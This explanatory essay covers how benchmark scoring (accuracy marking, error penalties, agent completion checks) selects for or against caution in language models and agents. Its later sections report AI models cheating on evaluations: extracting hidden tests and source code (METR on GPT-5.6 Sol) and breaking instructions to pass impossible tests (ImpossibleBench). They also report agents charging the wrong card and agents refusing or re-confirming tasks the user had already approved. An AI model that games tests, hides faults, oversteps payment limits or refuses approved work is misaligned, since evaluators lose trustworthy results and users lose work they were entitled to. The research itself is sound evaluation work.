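The version with the most votes may also be more or less cautious than the versions the developer discarded. The expected difference follows from a short formula:

expected change in the unscored quality = correlation with the score × selection intensity

The change is measured in standard deviations of that quality among the candidates. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen candidate's score is above the average. It averages 1.54 for the best of ten, as in the example of ten equal models.

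If the correlation between the score and the other quality is 0.7, the highest scorer will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical candidate in that quality too, so choosing by score also selects for the quality. If the correlation is 0, the expected difference is 0, and the choice selects neither for nor against the quality. If the correlation is -0.3, the highest scorer will on average be about half a standard deviation worse, so the choice selects against the quality. For example, suppose ten candidates admit doubt on an average of 40% of the questions they would get wrong, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. At a correlation of -0.3, the highest scorer would be expected to admit doubt on about 35% of the questions it would get wrong.

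The formula gives an average over many such choices. In the last example, about one winner in three would still admit doubt more often than the average candidate. The formula also assumes that the quality rises or falls roughly linearly with the score, and that the person choosing looks only at the score. The value of 1.54 assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

The correlation must also be measured among the candidates themselves. A developer choosing between ten versions of one model can't rely on a correlation from a public leaderboard, where the models differ greatly in size.

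Noise in the scores weakens all these effects. If half of the variance in scores is noise unrelated to the quality, a correlation of -0.3 with the noise-free score becomes about -0.21 with the observed one. A noisier test is therefore worse at finding good models, but selecting on it also does less harm to qualities it doesn't measure. Adding candidates strengthens selection slowly. The selection intensity for the best of 100 is about 2.5, so a correlation of -0.3 lowers the quality by only about three quarters of a standard deviation. Repeated rounds of selection are the larger danger.

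### Goodhart's law

The formula treats the correlation as fixed, but heavy optimisation can change it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

When models haven't been trained for a particular test, high scores mostly reflect general ability, which also makes models better at other work, so the scores are a useful guide to how well they will do that work. A developer who needs a higher score will look for the easiest way to get one, and training a model on the test's format may be easier than improving it in general. If some developers do this much more than others, differences in scores come to reflect practice more than ability, and scores correlate less with performance on other work. The correlation can even become negative if the practice replaces training on other skills.

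Singh and colleagues showed part of this process by training versions of a model on different mixtures of data while keeping the amount of training the same. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 stored prompts on which a language model judges the answers. ArenaHard's results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. When the share of training data from Arena rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

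Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result is not evidence about Arena scores. The researchers did not test whether the gain would carry over to Arena. If it does not, the near-perfect correlation between the two benchmarks broke down as soon as someone trained for ArenaHard. If it does, a developer can climb Arena's ranking by a method that does little for other work. Goodhart's law applies to ArenaHard in the first case and to Arena in the second.

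### Whether rankings hold up better than scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including the warning in Goodhart's law, but argues that benchmarks worked anyway. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, his essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems introducing his book on the subject, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test sets away. Instead, they put them on the internet and competed on them for years, and image recognition improved enormously.

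Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores do not. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even when the sets are similar, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other datasets. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this by building a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

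This result is consistent with the uncertain order at the top of SWE-bench Verified. The ImageNet designs came from years of progress and differed by large margins, which luck rarely reverses. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders were only two tasks ahead of third place. A benchmark can therefore be a good guide to which designs advanced a field without being much help in choosing which of this month's top three models to buy.

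Language models also break a condition that held in the ImageNot experiment, where every design trained on the same data. Their developers use different and often secret data, so one model may have seen far more material resembling a test than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam. He also says that the old stability of rankings does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest. (The composite indexes that buyers consult have their own sensitivity to the choice of tests and weights.)

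Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much unequal preparation affects rankings. They ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same practice data for that benchmark. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, -1 for opposite ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that, on average, two benchmarks placed about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the extra training and about 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

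Differences in subject did not fully explain the disagreement. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but their agreement was only 0.55 for the released models and rose to 0.84 after equal preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar change for the same two tests with a method that needs no separate practice data.

Hardt's defence therefore only partly applies to language models. The rankings become fairly stable once every model has had the same preparation, but public leaderboards rank models as their developers released them. The experiment also used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly multiple-choice tests, so the result may not hold for leading models that work as agents.

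Which ranking is more useful depends on the customer. A company that plans to train a model further on its own data should care about the ranking after equal preparation, since its own training will remove much of the advantage some models start with. A company that will use the model as it comes benefits from the developer's preparation if its work resembles the test. Otherwise, it may be choosing a model for preparation that doesn't help with its work.

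## How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing over admitting doubt

Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses when it is uncertain loses nothing under this rule and sometimes gains a point. If two models are equally knowledgeable, the one that admits doubt therefore scores lower, so choosing the higher scorer selects against caution.

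### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, giving that answer earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. On a four-option question, even a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer. Their proof relies on the fact that some answer has to be right, so at least one has a chance above zero.

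An error penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. On a four-option question with a penalty of one third, a blind guess scores zero on average. A tester can get the same effect by giving t points for a blank answer and zero for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each question's score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into the penalty scheme, so both rank models identically.

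Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. One guesses at the remaining 50 and gets 20% of them right, while the other abstains.

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy | Score at L = 0.25 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Abstainer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The two models tie at a penalty of 0.25 because the threshold is then 20%, which is also the chance that any given guess is right. More generally, the ranking of two models reverses when the penalty passes the difference in their accuracy divided by the difference in their error rates, which here is 10/40.

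The example favours the abstaining model by assuming that it skips exactly the questions it would get wrong. A real model will skip some questions it would have got right and answer others wrongly with high confidence. When wrong answers are penalised, abstaining raises the score only if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well.

Exam boards have long known that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, lists exams that deduct points for wrong answers or once did, including India's JEE and NEET and older versions of the American SAT. Candidates can read the rule in the instructions and decide when to guess. Benchmarks that penalise errors have mostly left the rule out of the prompt, so the model cannot adjust to it.

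### Abstaining from doubt and refusing on policy

A model may leave a question unanswered because it is unsure, for example about the date of an obscure treaty. It may also know the answer but withhold it under its developer's policy, for example when asked how to make a nerve agent. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that an ability score should give credit only when a model abstains because it is unsure. Safety tests already score policy refusals, and a single number for both would mix ability with obedience.

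An outside observer can't easily tell whether a model declined a question because it was unsure of the answer or because it was too cautious about policy. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a language model to label each reply as right, wrong or not attempted, and the label doesn't record why the model declined. A model that refused harmless questions out of misplaced caution would therefore appear to be admitting doubt.

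Right-or-wrong marking also gives no credit for partial answers. If a model is asked for a person's birthday and correctly replies "sometime in autumn" because it doesn't know the exact date, it scores zero, the same as if it had given a wrong date. Even a scheme with a third category for blank answers has no obvious place for this reply.

### Where false answers come from

Marking does not create false answers in the first place. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Their argument compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be turned into a judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and reject it otherwise. If that judge often errs, the model must also write many false statements. Leaving out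 two correction terms that are usually small, the theorem is

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

where the statements to judge are half valid and half random errors.

A model can learn to judge spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model that never saw the right date in training can't tell them apart. In a simplified setting, the researchers show that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It should rarely miss the capital of France, which appears constantly.

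The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know". However, it applies only to models whose probabilities still match their training text, and later training can break that match. Developers have greatly reduced false answers this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that they haven't reduced them further because of how benchmarks are marked.

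### How many tests mark this way

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The ten included GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a reply containing made-up facts. The researchers inferred this from the instructions and did not test how the graders treat such replies.

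Language-model graders can make bluffing pay better still. They sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

The count of nine out of ten fairly describes what leaderboards used at the time, but it makes the problem look more uniform than it is. One of the nine, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing 300 words without a comma, which leaves little to be unsure about. Some tests did reward admitting doubt, such as the social-bias test BBQ on HELM's safety leaderboard. But the leaderboards that HELM and others put first, and that developers quoted in announcements, gave no credit for it.

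Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and most models had errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a measure of false answers. A model that answered every question wrongly but gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, yet its answers would still mislead a user who ignored the confidence figures.

### Two small models that swap places

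A comparison of OpenAI's o4-mini and the later GPT-5-mini shows what right-or-wrong marking can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. They first left the questions unchanged, then added a statement that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
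| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Measured by accuracy alone, GPT-5-mini is 4.6 percentage points worse than o4-mini, but its error rate is 56 points lower. GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than 0.08 of the credit given for a right one, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks a false answer does less than a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good.

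When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate. It had trailed the other model earlier because it left questions blank.

The table also shows that its doubts were well placed. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When pushed to guess, it answered an extra 62% of the test and gained 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. (This assumes that the instruction changed little about the questions it would have answered anyway.)

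### The SimpleQA experiment

Two models from different generations differ in many ways, so Kalai and colleagues' experiment offers a cleaner comparison. It tested four leading models with and without a method for abstaining. With the method, each model answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The idea is that a model that is making up a date will probably make up a different one next time.

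The researchers also varied whether the prompt stated the marking rule. Each cell gives the average score per question without the method, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
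| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 points. A model's error rate is its accuracy minus its score at L = 1, so GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, and Grok 4's from 47% to 15%. A developer selecting for accuracy would reject the method, even though it removed about two thirds of these two models' errors.

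When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved every score, including accuracy. Part of this result follows from the design. The method can't raise accuracy by abstaining, so for the accuracy column the researchers replaced it with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The gains of one or two points in that column show that a second try helps a little, but they aren't evidence that a model can now abstain without losing accuracy.

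At a penalty of 1, the method also won when the rule was unstated, usually by a larger margin than when it was stated. Applying an error penalty after the test, without mentioning it to the model, would therefore have been enough to reverse the developer's decision.

Stating the rule did help the models used without the method. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told that each error would lose a point. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough, because they overestimated how often they were right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method and would have done better by leaving the whole test blank.

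### Whether training for right answers makes models abstain less

The SimpleQA experiment shows which version a score would favour in model selection. Optimisation could do more damage, because developers can also train models on problems that reward only right answers. Ravikumar, who surveys the evidence, notes that a test such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, serves both purposes. Its scores affect which models look good, and training on it directly rewards a model for producing the right number but not for declining to answer.

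The most direct evidence Ravikumar cites is a 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues. They trained models to reason by rewarding right answers, then gave them tasks for which the necessary tool was missing or only an irrelevant one was available. As the training reward rose, the models invented tools more often. This happened even when the training consisted only of GSM8K problems, which involve no tools. Ravikumar infers that the models had learned to always produce an answer. Yin and colleagues reduced the inventions with further training, but this made the models less useful.

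AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built in 2025, covers 20 datasets and measures whether models abstain when they should. According to Ravikumar, its creators found that reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average, even in subjects that the training had covered. The average comes from only two pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one counterpart without that training. It is a reason for concern, but two pairs can't establish how reasoning models behave in general. (Longer reasoning may add to the problem, since it gives a model room to supply missing facts by itself.)

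But of OpenAI's two small models, both with reasoning training, one left 3% of SimpleQA questions blank and the other left 63%. Developers can evidently undo much of whatever training for right answers does to abstention.

### How rankings change when errors cost points

Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, using penalties of 1 and 2. The models are long out of date, but they range from guessing constantly to answering almost nothing, which makes the effect easy to see.

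| Model | Right | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | −5.4 | −53.5 | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | −22.6 | −83.4 | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | −7.2 | −43.3 | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | −13.4 | −50.3 | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | −81.9 | −172.4 | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | −55.3 | −118.7 | 63.4% | 28.5% |
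| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | −13.6 | −32.9 | 19.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | −14.5 | −34.1 | 19.6% | 75.3% |

GPT-4o ranks second by accuracy but sixth at a penalty of 1, just behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. At a penalty of 2, the two models that left three quarters of the test blank rank first and second, although they have less factual knowledge than almost all the others. Every score at both penalties is negative, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have ranked first in both cases with a score of zero.

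A penalty for wrong answers can thus over-reward leaving questions blank, just as scoring by accuracy over-rewards guessing. A model beats a program that answers nothing only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold, and the best of these eight models reached 47%. Ravikumar therefore wants testers to publish the rankings at a range of penalties, along with each model's abstention rate, so that readers can use the ranking that reflects how serious errors are in their own work. One range covers every case because any set of rewards for right, wrong and blank answers gives the same ranking as some threshold.

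Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, rescored four other groups of published results and found eight pairs of models that swapped places at penalties below 2.3. In one case, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% at a penalty of 0.83. Some penalty will reverse the order whenever the more accurate model also makes more errors, so the size of the penalty matters more than the swap itself. A penalty below 1 is a mild penalty for a false answer in medicine or law.

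The leaderboard for AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, already uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Its index runs from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude models led the index because they gave fewer false answers (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook them with a score of 13, mainly through better accuracy. It was one of only four models out of 40 to score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

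Ranking models by accuracy and by caution still produced different winners in 2026. In one Artificial Analysis ranking that year, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. This rate is also inadequate by itself, because a model that knows very little can score well by declining nearly everything it doesn't know. In another 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Version 1.1 of the test, on the Artificial Analysis site, includes a net score as well as accuracy and the hallucination rate.

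In the company's Intelligence Index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding false answers for 5%. The abstainer in the 100-question example would get ten index points, five for accuracy and five for a hallucination rate of zero. The guesser would get six points for accuracy and none for avoiding false answers, so abstaining now earns more points on this test. But the other 85% of the index comes from tests on which a model that leaves a task undone can expect little or nothing, and a developer who wants a higher index score has more to gain there.

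### How penalties can go wrong

Errors in the answer key limit how high the penalty for wrong answers can sensibly go. Ravikumar cites a 2025 audit that found errors in 6.5% of MMLU's questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. If each error makes the key wrong, a virologist who knew every answer would match the key only 43% of the time, and with a penalty of 1 would score higher by leaving every question blank. At the average error rate, the same would be true for someone who knew every answer if the penalty were above about 14.

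Developers who penalize errors during training face a different risk. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions of which it usually got 80% wrong and nearly always got the other 20% right. The model lost 4.5 points for each wrong answer, so it should have answered only when it was more than 82% sure. Ideally, it would have kept answering the easy questions and skipped the hard ones.

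Instead, the model stopped answering almost all questions. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability that it would answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to respond, it was still right at least 94% of the time on average, so it had not lost the ability to answer them correctly. This happened in all three runs.

The researchers' explanation is that training pushed the model towards declining because answering every question in the mixture lost about two points per question. The decision to answer drew on features shared by all questions, so the push spread from the hard ones to the easy ones. Once the model hardly ever answered, it rarely earned anything by answering, and the signal that could have corrected it disappeared. Developers usually add a term that holds a model close to its starting version, but that term's pull faded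 by the same factor as the signal. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones.

A developer watching the average reward could mistake this failure for steady improvement, because the reward rises from about −2 towards 0 as the model stops answering.

The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer every question and state its confidence, rewarding honest confidence as well as right answers. Whoever deploys the model then sets the confidence threshold. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this led to 98% coverage (the share of questions answered) and 94% accuracy. Without the remedy, the larger model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

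Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and used small models from one family. Other teams have trained with a penalty of 1 and reduced false answers without making the models abstain excessively. The experiment is therefore a reason to take care when training with penalties, but not to avoid them when scoring finished models.

A model may also abstain more often for some groups of users than for others. If it abstains on medical questions in Swahili because its knowledge is too limited, it is following the rule, but its Swahili-speaking users get less help than other users. Ravikumar recommends reporting abstention by language and group, together with accuracy on the questions attempted, to show whether the model abstains more than its knowledge warrants.

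### Users who state no penalty, and models that abstain anyway

People almost never state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question, so Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. The right amount of caution also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, and a good assistant should recognise the difference without being told.

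A model could learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions points. To rule that out, testers would need questions that don't state the stakes, and they would have to agree on a suitable penalty for each. Stating the rules in the prompt avoids that disagreement, but it tests whether a model obeys a given threshold rather than whether it can judge when one is needed.

The strongest objection to this account is that some models abstain often even though accuracy rewards guessing. In the SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions blank when no marking rule was stated, while Gemini 3 Pro left almost none. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Anthropic and OpenAI trained these models to admit doubt and accepted the lower scores, so accuracy can't be their only criterion for releasing a model.

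Ravikumar takes the objection seriously but argues that such training reduces the problem without eliminating it. He relies partly on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. It shows that a system that always answers, and treats different wordings of a question consistently, must give false answers infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. He acknowledges that today's language models lack the consistency the theorem assumes, so it has little bearing on them. His better point, which he offers as a conjecture, is that honesty training helps where a model detects its own uncertainty but may do nothing where it is confidently wrong.

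The case against right-or-wrong marking holds up without the theorem. Kalai and colleagues have shown that accuracy is a misleading measure of a method that removes most false answers, and that GPT-5-mini ranked lower because of its caution. They have not shown that any developer dropped such a method because of its score, or how many of today's false answers would disappear if benchmarks changed their marking. Ravikumar says he would consider new marking rules useful but no longer necessary if honesty training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a demanding test of when to abstain.

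## How task-completion scores treat agents that ask, stop or cheat

An agent that guesses may charge the wrong credit card, where a chatbot might only give someone a wrong date. Most agent benchmarks score only whether the agent completed its task, so a wrong charge and a sensible refusal can both earn zero. An agent may also pass the test without doing the work, and its score then depends on whether the testers notice and what they do about it.

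### From start state to score

An agent test has a start state, a set of tools, usually a limit on steps, and an automatic check of the result. In SWE-bench, the start state is a software project as it stood before its maintainers fixed a fault. The agent gets a description of the fault and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. According to Epoch AI, the scorer applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails until someone fixes the fault, and the other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything.

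In τ-bench, a customer-service test, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one. WebArena, which tests how agents use websites, checks the state of the site at the end and gives no credit to an agent that runs out of steps.

Suppose a customer with two saved cards asks an agent to book a certain flight but doesn't say which card to charge, and the agent has no other way to tell. The answer key contains one booking, paid for with the second card.

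| What the agent does | Score if nobody answers questions | Score if a simulated customer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a card | 1 half the time, otherwise 0 | 1 half the time, otherwise 0 |
| Asks which card to use | 0 | 1 if it finishes within the step limit |
| Stops and explains why | 0 | 0 |

If nobody answers, picking a card earns half a point on average and the other two choices earn nothing. Right-or-wrong marking creates the same incentive to guess on factual questions, and an error penalty would change it in the same way. If a simulated customer answers, asking is the better choice unless the extra step makes the agent run out of steps more than half the time. Completion scoring therefore discourages questions mainly when the test includes nobody to answer them.

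Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that guessing scores at least as well as asking under most current scoring rules. They call the resulting incentive to go ahead without justification "compliance bias". In AgentBench, one of their examples, the scorer compares the agent's final database table with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly gets the same score as one that looked it up.

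The scorer in the example gives no extra credit for care, but looking up the number still raises an agent's expected score because guesses will often be wrong. Completion scoring reliably denies a point to an agent that stops, but not to one that checks.

### What happened when researchers read the logs

The best evidence on how completion scores treat cautious agents comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, and had a language model search many of the logs for specific behaviours. On the three benchmarks where they looked for checking, agents that used tools to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Agents may check more often when a task is going well, but the result gives no sign that this kind of caution lowers completion scores.

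Kapoor and colleagues point out that on web-agent benchmarks, leaking someone's card details costs an agent no more than declining to act, because both earn zero. The leak is hypothetical, but the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks contain real mistakes with simulated customers' money. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In another run, it paid with the wrong card and couldn't reverse the payment. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method.

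The researchers threw out the scores from these runs because an error in the benchmark's official code caused the harness to show the agents examples from the test itself. The error should have made the tasks easier, so it is unlikely to explain the wrong charges.

Another benchmark, AssistantBench, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed it by declining to answer even when it had found the right information, which lowered its accuracy. Some other agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. When agents couldn't find the answer, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank, but the harness's were to return an answer and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the scorer counted as a wrong answer.

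AssistantBench therefore selects against some cautious behaviour. Some of the lost accuracy is deserved, though, because an agent that finds the answer but withholds it is less useful to its owner.

### The agent that did nothing

An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite this result as part of their case that benchmarks don't value abstention. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which first reported the result, describes the opposite fault, in which a benchmark gives credit to an agent that does nothing.

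The benchmark's designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible, for example by having a customer ask to change a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. In the retail part of the test, where only 6% of tasks are impossible, doing nothing scores very low.

On the impossible airline tasks, τ-bench rewards agents for not acting, but it gives the same credit to an agent that understood the ticket rules and one that produced nothing. To interpret a score of 40% on the airline test, a reader needs to know that an empty program gets 38%. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing suitable baselines alongside agents' scores.

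### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a small test with 144 scenarios in personnel management and server administration. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent should hold back because it lacks something it needs before acting, such as a required detail or the user's approval. The other 24 are versions of the same tasks with the missing piece supplied, so the agent should go ahead.

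They tested seven models in three set-ups. The first had no policy on when to pause, the second put such a policy in the prompt, and the third added software outside the model that could block an action before it happened. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of authorised tasks completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
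| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With no policy, a buyer choosing by completed tasks would pick Llama 3.1 8B, which blocked the fewest hazardous actions. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two rates in the first set-up is about −0.6. If it also held among the models a buyer was considering, choosing by completion would favour less cautious models. But with only seven models, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about one time in six.

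Claude Opus 4.6 completed only seven of the 24 authorised tasks even before it was given a safety policy, which suggests that completion scores have not taught every agent to keep going. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe this as another form of compliance bias, but that stretches the term, since the model was refusing to do what the user had clearly approved.

Adding a policy to the prompt made GPT-4o block far more hazardous actions, but the model then completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. A benchmark with only hazardous tasks would have shown a large improvement.

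The outside check did best overall, but its lead may shrink on unfamiliar work because its designers built it to look for the same kinds of missing information and approval that they had put into the scenarios. The scenarios were also less varied than you might expect from their number, because the researchers generated them from 24 human-written originals.

### One model, three time horizons

Testers also have to decide how to score an agent that cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

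METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On its standard harness, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

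| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore ranks below it under the first rule and above it under the other two.

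METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants finished work. This can understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards finding holes in the test rather than the skill being tested. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

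METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review did not alter its conclusions.)

If developers select models by a score that counts every detected cheat as a failure, they favour models that cheat without getting caught as well as models that don't cheat. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But it adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had merely learned to hide them.

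### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat. It uses programming tests altered to contradict the written task. For example, the task might require a function to return 2, while a test passes only if it returns 3. Models are told to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. They can pass only by breaking those instructions, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

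GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on SWE-bench, 54% in another, and 2.9% in a set of simpler, single-function problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a solvable task, GPT-5 can also pass honestly, so these rates don't mean that it earned half of its ordinary SWE-bench score by cheating.

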